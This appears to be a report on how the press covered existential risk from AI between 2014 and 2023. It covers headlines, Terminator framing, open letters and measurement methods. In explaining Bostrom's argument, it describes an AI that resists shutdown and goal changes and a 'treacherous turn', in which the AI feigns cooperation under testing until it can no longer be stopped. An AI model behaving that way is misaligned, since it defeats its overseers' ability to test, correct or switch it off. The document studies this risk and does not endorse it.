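# How mainstream coverage of AI existential risk changed from 2014 to 2023

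## What existential risk from AI means and how a change in coverage can be judged

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or do permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised some form of this worry in the early decades of computing. General newspapers, magazines and broadcasters seldom covered it before 2014, when warnings from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking made headlines, often beside pictures of film robots. In 2023, after OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT, major outlets reported that leading AI researchers, company heads and governments were concerned about the risk.

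### Existential risk and loss of control

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the standard definition of an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Bostrom (2014), in the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, applied the term to machines far more intelligent than people. Extinction alone would make a poor definition. As Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only because the universe will eventually run down, so the catastrophe would be dying out early. Bostrom's definition also covers futures in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost.

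Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that pursues aims they do not share. Definitions differ in how much control must be lost. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments commissioned, requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. That definition would include a system that is merely erratic, although the paper reviews only systems that seek power.

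Neither definition mentions extinction. According to a footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a permanent loss of control could end in anything from a dystopia to the complete marginalization of humanity. It could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if everyone stayed alive. This is one reason a newspaper story about "losing control of AI" may not be about the same thing as a story about "AI wiping us out".

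Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues cite some who find extinction plausible and others who think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of models available up to mid-2025, which newer systems have since overtaken, and rated the evidence "weakly plausible". This rating measures the quality of the evidence, not probability. Because experts disagree, journalists can't be judged by whether they got the risk right.

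### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* brought the case for taking the risk seriously to general readers. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was not a superintelligence because it could only play chess.

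The argument starts from self-improvement. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) had already reasoned that a very capable machine could design better hardware and rewrite its own source code, and that the improved machine could then do the same. He thought that reaching roughly human-level intelligence was the hard part, and that going from there to superintelligence might take days.

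That process does not give the machine human values. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that how intelligent a machine is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be very good at all three and use them only to count grains of sand.

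Even goals this different share some sub-goals. A machine can usually do more for its goal while it is running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever the goal is. It has similar reasons to stop people from altering the goal and to gather resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Convergence*, a later web page, compares such machines to motorists, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel.

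Bostrom's best-known illustration of how AI could cause harm through competence, without malice, is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the 2003 paper, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing the goal, and the machine converts first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In the 2014 interview, Bostrom explained why people would not survive this. They might switch the machine off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies contain atoms it could use to make more.

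Bostrom argues that engineers could not rely on testing to show that such a machine is safe before they release it. He calls the problem the "treacherous turn" in a passage from the book that appears online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. While a machine with unwelcome goals is weak, it does best by cooperating, because cooperation gets it out of the laboratory. It acts on those goals only once nobody can stop it. Good test results would then not distinguish a safe machine from a dangerous one. This answers the obvious objection that engineers would test the machine first, but it also makes it hard to say what evidence from testing could ever count against his argument.

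The orthogonality thesis concerns only which minds are possible, and Bostrom noted that we cannot infer from it how easy any particular combination of intelligence and goal would be to build. His warning depends on two further claims: that a simple goal is easier to give a machine than a human-like set of values, and that most goals would be fatal to us if a powerful enough machine pursued them. One can accept the thesis and doubt either claim. The argument also does not include a date, and when the interviewer asked how long we had, Bostrom replied that nobody knows.

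Bostrom's argument differs in nearly every respect from the malicious robots of film. In the *Terminator* films, a military computer system called Skynet becomes self-aware and turns on the people who made it. Bostrom's argument requires neither self-awareness nor hostility, and the machine doesn't need a body, since it could begin by manipulating people into doing things for it. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reported that Bostrom devised the paperclip example to expose the mistake of picturing such machines as clever humans. Bostrom blamed a "good-story bias". A film needs heroes and a long struggle, but he thought it far more probable that nothing unusual would happen until everyone was suddenly dead. A reader who thinks the worry is about evil robots can dismiss it by pointing out that no engineer is trying to build one, but that reply doesn't address the paperclip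 example.

### News frames, and coverage before 2014

A news frame is the angle from which a journalist tells a story. It suggests what the problem is, who is credible and how seriously to take the matter. Two reporters can frame the same facts differently. The most important frame for this report is Terminator framing, which presents AI risk through pictures of malicious film robots or references to them.

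Sometimes a single article contains both the frame and the material that contradicts it. In 2012 the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price and two co-founders announced a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the university. The BBC's report, *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, opened with a picture of the Terminator and recounted the films' plot. Near the end it quoted Price's concern about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". This was Bostrom's point in one sentence, but readers who stopped at the headline would have seen only the robot uprising.

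*Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, lists six similar headlines about the centre and describes the damage they do. It argues that people filter out nonsense by its surface features, without weighing it, so they also dismiss anything that resembles something silly. In its account, editors pick the Terminator because everyone recognises it, other outlets copy the story, and journalists then form their own impressions from the resulting coverage. The post gives no measurements, so this is only a plausible mechanism, but it explains why a picture might matter as much as the text beneath it.

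Before 2014 such stories were occasional. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, traced the first British newspaper article to use the two terms together to 2007. In 2009 the *New York Times* reported that computer scientists were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. The Cambridge launch drew far more attention. The institute was also going to study climate change, nuclear war and biotechnology, but some tabloids called it a centre for Terminator studies, and Fox News used a similar label in *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University*.

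### Amount, share and treatment

"Coverage of AI risk has exploded" can mean at least three things. The amount of coverage is the number of articles that mention the risk. Its share is the proportion of AI articles that mention it. Treatment is how seriously writers take the risk in those articles. Any of these can change while the others stay the same, as some invented figures for one newspaper show.

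| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All articles | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Articles about AI | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| AI articles that raise existential risk | 20 | 200 |
| Share of AI articles | 2% | 2% |
| Risk articles that joke or use film robots | 15 | 50 |

The number of articles on the risk has risen tenfold, but its share of AI coverage has not changed, because the paper has published ten times as much about AI overall. The rise is therefore not evidence that editors came to consider the risk more important relative to other AI subjects.

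Articles on the risk rose from 0.02 to 0.2 percent of everything the paper printed, so a regular reader came across the idea ten times as often. This measure is closer to what readers saw, while the share of AI articles is a better guide to what journalists thought was important about AI.

Treatment changed too. The share of risk articles that were jocular fell from three-quarters in the first year to one-quarter in the second, but their number rose from 15 to 50. A critic who collected only those articles could accurately show that mockery had more than tripled. Collections of striking headlines are therefore weak evidence, whether they suggest that coverage became more mocking or more serious.

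### How researchers measure coverage

The easiest method is a keyword search of a news archive. Nerlich searched the database Nexis for articles that contained "existential risk" together with either "AI" or "artificial intelligence", found too many to read, and narrowed the search to British newspapers. Anyone with access can repeat this in minutes. But a keyword search can miss relevant articles that use different words. The BBC report on the Cambridge centre is about machines that might destroy humanity, but its text contains neither "AI" nor "artificial intelligence", so this search would miss it.

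Keyword searches also return articles that shouldn't be counted. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, retrieved 15,539 articles by keyword from 18 heavily visited news sites. They removed 4,827 duplicates and near-duplicates, 132 articles in other languages, and 4,525 that mentioned AI only outside the article's own text, such as in the page's code. That left 6,055 articles, so the raw count was more than two and a half times as large as the final one.

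Paid readers can judge what a passage means. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) extracted about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from more than three million *New York Times* articles published from 1986 to 2016. Three online workers, paid 15 cents a task, read each paragraph and marked whether it was optimistic or pessimistic and which of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed. An article counted as expressing a concern if one of its paragraphs did. Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of each year's AI articles that expressed each concern.

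Readers disagree, so the result depends on how many of them have to agree. Fast and Horvitz checked this for one concern, military uses of AI. When one reader's vote was enough, about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two votes eliminated the wrong labels but missed 41 percent of the genuine cases, and requiring three missed 82 percent. The true losses may be higher, because the check covered only paragraphs that at least one reader had marked. Fast and Horvitz settled for one vote, partly because some concerns were rare. Loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years, or about eight times a year. A few wrong labels could therefore distort its trend, and they did not run the same check on that concern.

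Fast and Horvitz's categories also need some care, because existential risk falls under two of them. One is "loss of control", which they explained with the examples of Skynet and the film *Ex Machina*. The other is a "singularity" (a runaway leap in machine intelligence) that replaces or kills humanity.

Software can process far more text than paid readers can. Ryazanov and colleagues ran a program over 49,120 sentences that mention AI. The program identifies the kind of situation each sentence describes and who plays which part in it. For a headline about artists warning against AI-generated images, it records a warning, with the artists as speakers and the use of the images as the topic. Linguists call these patterns semantic frames, which are different from news frames.

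The program analyzes only sentences that name AI, so it misses context. If one sentence introduces an AI system and the next reads "it could kill us all", the second isn't counted. The program can also miss tone, classifying a sentence in which Hawking warns about AI the same way in an earnest report and in a spoof. Ryazanov and colleagues partly made up for these limits by having two people read and classify samples of 200 sentences, but there is still no good substitute for reading the articles to identify ridicule.

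## Coverage in 2014 and 2015: famous warnings, Terminator references and ridicule

### How the warnings reached the news

On 1 May 2014 The Independent, a British newspaper, published a warning about AI by four scientists. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was an AI researcher who had co-written a standard textbook on the subject. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists. Hawking was the only one of the four named in the headline, which also mentioned *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film about AI that was then in cinemas.

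The four used the film to introduce their argument. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was tempting but would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history". They discussed autonomous weapons and economic upheaval before arguing that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They argued that people would prepare if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, yet they could name only four non-profit institutes seriously studying the equivalent problem with AI. Two days later, the UPI news agency story *Stephen Hawking* (2014) attributed the warning to Hawking, did not mention his co-authors until the second sentence and dropped the word "potentially".

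Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer, and several reviewers took its argument seriously. Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, thought Bostrom "most likely right" that nobody could switch off a superintelligence or change its goals. His doubts were about side issues, such as whether rival countries and companies would ever agree to develop the technology for everyone's benefit. The neuroscientist Christof Koch was less enthusiastic in his 2015 review for Scientific American, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* He found it absurd to take for granted that a superintelligence would spread through the universe, but wrote that the basic theory "should be taken seriously".

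The philosopher John Searle rejected the argument in the *New York Review of Books* of 9 October 2014. Searle argued that a machine would need real motives to want to destroy us, that real motives require consciousness, and that computers are not conscious. Ned O'Gorman, in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), found much of this persuasive but not very reassuring, because people already treat computers as if they had beliefs and desires. The more direct reply is that Bostrom's paperclip machine could destroy us without malice. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risk, quotes Russell's version of this reply. Russell was worried about "the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of a badly specified goal, and considered consciousness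 irrelevant.

The book also reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, according to Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016). The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a long profile from 2015, reported that supporters compared the book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. Even this more careful coverage sometimes had alarming headlines. *Slate* ran an excerpt about how intelligence relates to goals under the title "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines", according to MetaFilter's *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014).

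Elon Musk had recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". His most famous warning came on 24 October, at a centenary event for the aeronautics and astronautics department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), by a reporter who was there, Musk was answering a question from the audience. He said that, if he had to guess, AI was "probably" humanity's biggest existential threat, and that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. He added that "we are summoning the demon", and described a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon but is wrong.

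The headlines omitted Musk's "guess" and "probably". Live Science's called AI humanity's "Biggest Existential Threat". *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014), a short *Time* item based on a *Washington Post* report, said Musk had given his warning "in no uncertain terms". The most sensational headline, International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola*, ranked the remark above two of that autumn's most frightening news stories. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* followed the question in its headline with "Why Elon Musk thinks so" and compared Musk to the inventor who becomes Iron Man.

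Hawking gave his best-known warning when the BBC asked about the new version of the software he used to speak, which relied on a basic form of AI to suggest words. He replied that primitive AI had been very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster and humans, who evolve slowly, could not compete. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, published on 2 December 2014, also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time". Carpenter thought the outcome would probably be good, but said a machine more intelligent than us might conceivably destroy us.

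Hawking and Musk each gave a conclusion and a vivid phrase but little of the reasoning. Hawking explained why machines might overtake people but not why they would then harm people, and Musk's demon suggested that AI would be malicious, the idea Bostrom was trying to correct. A journalist who wanted the full argument had to read Bostrom's book. MIRI complained in January 2015 that most readers had probably come away with only "Stephen Hawking thinks AI is scary!"

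### Film robots, celebrities and ridicule

Terminator framing, reliance on celebrities and ridicule often appeared together in this coverage, but each also appeared without the others.

AFP (2014) reported Hawking's interview earnestly but added its own comparison to the *Terminator* films. Kedmey's item on Musk mentions no film and makes no jokes, but it consists entirely of a celebrity's remarks and quotes nobody who works on AI. Tsjeng (2014) took a mocking tone in *Stephen Hawking*, a piece for the culture magazine *Dazed*. Below the headline, readers were addressed as "puny meat sacks" and told to embrace their true masters, and the piece ended with advice to stockpile weapons. Tsjeng also quoted Hawking and Musk accurately and at some length, so a reader could have learned more about the warnings from this piece than from Kedmey's.

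| Report | Warning | Film reference, and who made it | Dissenter quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live Science | Musk at MIT | HAL 9000 from *2001* (Musk) | None |
| Kedmey | Musk at MIT | None | None |
| International Business Times | Musk at MIT | HAL 9000 (Musk) | None |
| The Christian Science Monitor | Musk at MIT | Iron Man (the reporter); HAL 9000 and *Terminator* (Musk) | Roger McNamee, investor |
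| BBC | Hawking interview | None | Rollo Carpenter, chatbot developer |
| AFP | Hawking interview | *Terminator* (the agency) | None |
| Tsjeng | Hawking interview | *Terminator* and *I, Robot* (Tsjeng) | None |

Only two of the seven reports quoted anyone who disagreed. McNamee's objection, made to the business channel CNBC, was that worrying about AI was irrelevant next to government surveillance, unwinnable wars and pollution. None of the seven quoted a university AI researcher on either side. Seven reports are too few to show how common each treatment was, but they show that coverage of the same remark varied in whether it mentioned film robots and whether it included a second opinion.

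Some of the film references came from the people journalists quoted. In June 2014 Musk told CNBC that he invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on the technology, and explained, "There have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator." *A.I. "is our biggest existential threat"*, a web page compiled from two *Guardian* articles by Alex Hern and Samuel Gibbs, prints this remark with a picture of the villain from *Terminator 2*. The picture misrepresents Bostrom's argument, but it fairly illustrates what Musk said. The Terminator is widely recognised, so people trying to be understood on television had the same reason to mention it as editors had to print it.

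### The first open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, with Tegmark as its president, hosted about 70 researchers in Puerto Rico for a conference on AI safety, which it closed to the press. On 11 January it published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories asked for research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, though an attached research document has a section on superintelligence.

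Reports on this mild letter varied widely. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), on the website Phys.org, had a headline that matched the letter, but placed it above a photograph of a humanoid robot. IFLScience ran a caption about acting now "to prevent the creation of terminators". Statt's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), on the technology site CNET, began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which Statt said was decades away.

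In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Erik Sofge attacked the CNET headline and a BBC headline about reining in AI research. Sofge complained that neither outlet had interviewed anyone who worked on the letter, and that both had instead used old quotations from Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers. Sofge interviewed Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter. Selman said that AI taking over was "one angle that you could worry about", but not a big worry for the letter's drafters. Sofge also interviewed Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, who was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing but superintelligence. Sofge concluded that many journalists were lying to their readers as well as missing the point.

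Soon afterwards Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and spoke of scenarios in which "recovery of human civilization does not occur". That is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Sofge admitted in an update to the article that he had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence", or perhaps underestimated how panicked Musk was.

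The update weakens the accusation of lying more than it weakens the complaint about method. Bostrom and several MIRI researchers had signed the letter, so a reporter had good reason to connect it with loss of control. CNET's error was to bring a sociopath into the story, and a phone call to one of the drafters would probably have cleared that up. Even so, the institute did not disown the reports. In *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, Galef (2015) listed the CNET and BBC stories on the institute's website as sample coverage, alongside *Popular Science*.

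### Objections from researchers, and the Luddite Award

*Popular Science* published a second attack, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, in March 2015, this time on the warnings themselves. In it, Dileep George, a co-founder of Vicarious, an AI company Musk had invested in, said that researchers were "a long way away" from building anything that should concern the public. Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, stressed how hard human-level AI would be to create. Yoshua Bengio, who led a machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal and later changed his view of the risk, said that people in his field were worried by "the fear-mongering that is happening". He thought it might put off students and investors, and that someone who believed in the danger might attack researchers.

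George, LeCun, Bengio and Selman had all signed the open letter. This looks inconsistent only if one reads the letter as CNET presented it. A researcher could want work on making AI reliable while thinking superintelligence very distant and disliking the headlines. Future of Life Institute's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) described the common ground as agreement "that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". The institute had an interest in finding agreement, and signing such a general letter does not show that someone was worried about extinction. But the signatures rule out the simple split between alarmed celebrities and AI researchers that much of the mocking coverage described.

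Some researchers thought their own field shared the blame. In *Don't think of a Killer Robot* (2015), a statement to a panel at a major AI conference that summer, Arizona State University computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described the "whiplash" speed with which the press had gone from calling AI a disappointment to predicting its takeover. He attributed this partly to outsiders and over-the-top reporting, but argued that AI researchers had contributed by letting autonomous weapons dominate coverage of their own conference. He said they should put more effort into explaining the benefits of AI.

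The most organised ridicule came through the Luddite Award, an annual prize named after the English workers who smashed machines. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives it to what it considers the year's worst anti-technology idea. In January 2016 the foundation announced that "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" had won the 2015 award, ahead of nine other nominees that included states restricting automatic licence plate readers. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said that Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites, but that doomsday talk would erode support for research by frightening policymakers and the public.

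The winners received 27 percent of a public vote, but ITIF did not say in its announcement how many people voted or who they were. The award is good evidence of one think tank's opinion but not of the public's.

Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, had already replied to the nomination on 24 December. They pointed out that by this standard Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener would also count as Luddites, and that Atkinson had misrepresented Bostrom by bringing in self-awareness. Their strongest point was that investment in AI had reached record levels during the two years in which the warnings were in the news, although Atkinson and Bengio both feared that alarm would drive away funding. The predicted loss of support had therefore not happened by the end of 2015, though investment might have grown even faster without the warnings.

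### What the *New York Times* printed

Observers at the time disagreed about the quality of the coverage. In the same month that Sofge declared it had hit "rock bottom", the MIRI article expressed surprise at the "positivity and thoughtfulness" of most of it. Neither judgment was based on a count of articles.

Fast and Horvitz measured the coverage, though only in the *New York Times*. Over the thirty years they studied, optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s, although it rose from a very low level. The 231 mentions were fewer than one in thirty of the paragraphs they collected. Critics who sensed that the fear was spreading were right, but panic did not dominate the paper's coverage.

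Musk and Hawking can also take only limited credit or blame, because the paper's AI coverage began to climb steeply in late 2009, almost five years before the *Independent* article. Fast and Horvitz could not establish the cause, but they noted that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting where AI researchers had discussed the long-term future of their field. Horvitz and Selman had chaired the panel behind that meeting.

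Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on their labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI, to see whether fear of losing control was rising beyond one newspaper. They found a similar rise from 2010 to 2015. This supports the trend, but it isn't evidence of how other newspapers covered AI. The study also did not measure mockery or film references, most of which probably appeared outside the *New York Times*. It remains unknown how much of the coverage in 2014 and 2015 was joking.

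### Was the danger too remote to take seriously?

Much of the ridicule assumed that machines with the necessary abilities were too far off to be worth worrying about. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told people to relax because, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years might bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard". Selman, who was more careful, told Sofge that it was much less clear whether computers would become "great programmers, or great mathematicians" than whether they would match people at vision or speech. He said the barriers "may actually be fundamental".

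Selman's doubt became outdated less than twelve years later. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude (*Understanding AI*, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

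Even in 2015, the remoteness of the danger was a weak reason to mock the warnings, because Bostrom had not claimed that it was close. As the MIRI article pointed out, he expected human-level AI later than many experts did. In a 2013 survey, the most cited AI researchers put the chance of its arriving by 2070 at 90 percent, but Bostrom thought such estimates gave too little weight to later dates.

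Selman also doubted that adding computing power would set off a runaway improvement in a machine's abilities, and the proof does not test this. It also does not settle the question of extinction, which depends on what aims such machines would pursue and whether people could stop them, neither of which can be judged from skill at mathematics.

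## Coverage in 2023: extinction risk as serious news

Coverage of the risk was already growing before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nerlich searched Nexis in June 2023 and found more than 2,000 English-language items since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers, with a clear rise from around 2017. Her total includes the unusually busy first five months of 2023, and she did not give a figure for each year. In 2017 Musk called AI "a fundamental existential risk for civilisation" and joined 115 other specialists in asking for a ban on autonomous weapons. In 2018 British papers reported a warning from 26 experts about malicious uses of AI. In 2020 *The Guardian* introduced its readers to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who thought AI more likely than climate change to cause an existential catastrophe.

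### March: the pause letter and laughter at the White House

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, which asked for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The institute's January 2015 letter had only asked for research. The *Financial Times* attributed the new request to "more than a thousand eminent individuals" from universities, politics and the technology industry. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* credited it to Musk and "hundreds of other innovators and experts". Reporters still singled out Musk, but they were now covering a specific demand that companies and governments could accept or refuse.

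Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for *TIME*, he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". *TIME* had covered Musk's 2014 warning in a short item based on a newspaper's report, but in 2023 it published a specialist's own argument, in much starker terms than Musk's.

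Within days, Yudkowsky's sentence came up at the White House briefing of 30 March. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Peter Doocy of Fox News said that an expert from MIRI expected everyone on Earth to die unless AI development stopped indefinitely. The room laughed. Doocy asked Jean-Pierre, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" She laughed too, and told him that his delivery was "quite something".

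News outlets treated the exchange differently. Fox News gave it a sober headline about the White House responding to concerns. *The Independent*'s *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means…* (Asher, 2023) led with the laugh, but a straight summary underneath said that Doocy wanted to know whether the president was as concerned as some AI experts. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* treated it as comedy, with a headline about the "Slaughter of All Life On Earth In Robot Apocalypse" and a reference to "self-aware machines". Yudkowsky had mentioned neither robots nor self-awareness in the passage Doocy quoted.

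The reporters may have been laughing at Doocy more than at Yudkowsky, since Doocy's deadpan question invited laughter and Jean-Pierre's reply was about how he had asked it. Still, nobody in the room seems to have taken the prediction as ordinary news.

### April and May: the *Financial Times* and Geoffrey Hinton

On 15 April the *Financial Times* published a long essay that Nerlich lists as "The dangerous race to God-like AI". It described alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that match human values, as "essentially an unsolved research problem". It also named people who worked on alignment, including Shane Legg, who led the alignment team at the AI company DeepMind. Most reports of Musk's and Hawking's warnings in 2014 had neither discussed alignment nor named researchers working on it.

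The essay's example of alignment was less helpful. OpenAI's researchers had trained GPT-4 to refuse when someone asked how to self-harm or how to get bigoted language past Twitter's filters. An earlier version without this training had answered both questions. The example does show researchers shaping what a model does, but it is very different from the problem of a machine that resists being switched off. A reader could have concluded that alignment was mainly about stopping chatbots from being offensive. The term was new to most people. Nerlich, who studies how the press writes about science, wrote that she had heard of alignment only in connection with car tyres until she began drafting her post.

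At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned publicly about the risk. *The Independent* reported his warning on 2 May. Hinton had done much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT, and journalists often called him a "godfather" of AI. Critics of the coverage in 2015 could complain that reporters relied on a physicist and a car manufacturer, but Hinton was an AI researcher.

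Two Oxford professors who disagreed with him, John Tasioulas and Nigel Shadbolt, also mentioned his resignation in an article for *The Times* headlined "6 ways to contain AI". They argued that humans were still in control and warned against too much regulation. Shadbolt had been making a similar case since January 2015, when he told *The Guardian* that simple programs running at large scale could wreak havoc, as viruses do, without any capacity for reflection.

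### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a 22-word statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2023) explained that the signatories kept it short because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat was or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the *New York Times* that a list of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message.

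*The Guardian* reported that hundreds of executives and academics had signed the statement, including the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Independent* ran the story under the headline "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn". The headline was slightly inaccurate, because the experts had asked governments to give the two dangers similar priority and had not estimated that they were equally large.

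The choice of sources had changed more than the accuracy of the headlines. *The Independent* quoted four people who had developed AI systems or run companies that did: Hinton, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. Only one of the seven 2014 reports compared in the previous section had quoted anyone who built AI for a living.

But the statement was only one sentence long, so journalists had to explain how extinction might happen. The BBC listed four dangers that the center had described: chemical weapons designed with AI, misinformation that destabilises society, power concentrated in a few hands, and people becoming dependent on machines, as in the film *Wall-E*. The list did not include the danger that Bostrom had written about, a machine that escapes human control and pursues its own aims.

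In June *TIME* put the words "The End of Humanity" on its cover, and *The Times* announced that the United States would join British prime minister Rishi Sunak's summit to "rein in 'existential' AI risk". Many British papers reported a warning from one of Sunak's advisers that within two years AI could be powerful enough to kill many humans, which would be a disaster but not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Nerlich describes a cartoon that soon blurred this distinction. In it, a man in a pub says that AI could kill humans within two years, so at least they can stop worrying about climate change.

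### Films, doubts and passing mentions

References to film robots continued, but they sometimes became shorthand in serious discussion. In the *Columbia Journalism Review* piece, Mike Laws asked John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whether AI should affect the Doomsday Clock, the magazine's annual estimate of how close humanity is to catastrophe. Laws apologised for thinking of Skynet as he asked. Mecklin used the same comparison to explain superintelligence, and said that experts disagreed about whether it would ever arrive.

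Newspapers also published prominent doubters. Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre that tabloids had linked to the Terminator in 2012, wrote in *The Independent* on 4 June that AI posed a "pandemic-scale threat" but would not wipe out humanity. *The Guardian* published an opinion article by the novelist Stephen Marche headlined "The apocalypse isn't coming". He called talk of extinction silly and, like other critics, a distraction, and used *Terminator 2* as an example of the wrong way to think about AI.

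The *Daily Mail* took the opposite line in a feature of about 2,000 words on whether AI could destroy humanity. It used sensational words such as "sinister" and "monstrous", and cited Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as "tech world luminaries". Yet it also explained Bostrom's paperclip example, which most of the 2014 news reports had left out. *Dazed* had similarly mixed jokes with accurate quotation.

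The master's dissertation *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025) closely examines five articles, including the *Mail*, *Times* and Marche articles. Horváthová searched British newspapers by keyword for the six months after ChatGPT's release and found 423 articles. She judged 196 relevant, spread over 33 newspapers, with the most in May. Most of the 196 mentioned existential risk only in passing. In the five she examined closely, writers tended to quote an influential person on the danger and then change the subject. An article in a Scottish paper, for instance, briefly mentioned an "existential threat" before discussing regulation, disinformation and what AI might do for Scotland's life sciences industry.

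Horváthová says she opposes the focus on distant catastrophe. She chose the five articles for their variety, so they cannot show how common each approach was. Her observation about passing mentions is based on the larger set and fits the way the extinction statement was written. Editors could treat a warning from Hinton or Altman as important news without explaining much of the reasoning behind it.

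### More articles, and a modest change in their content

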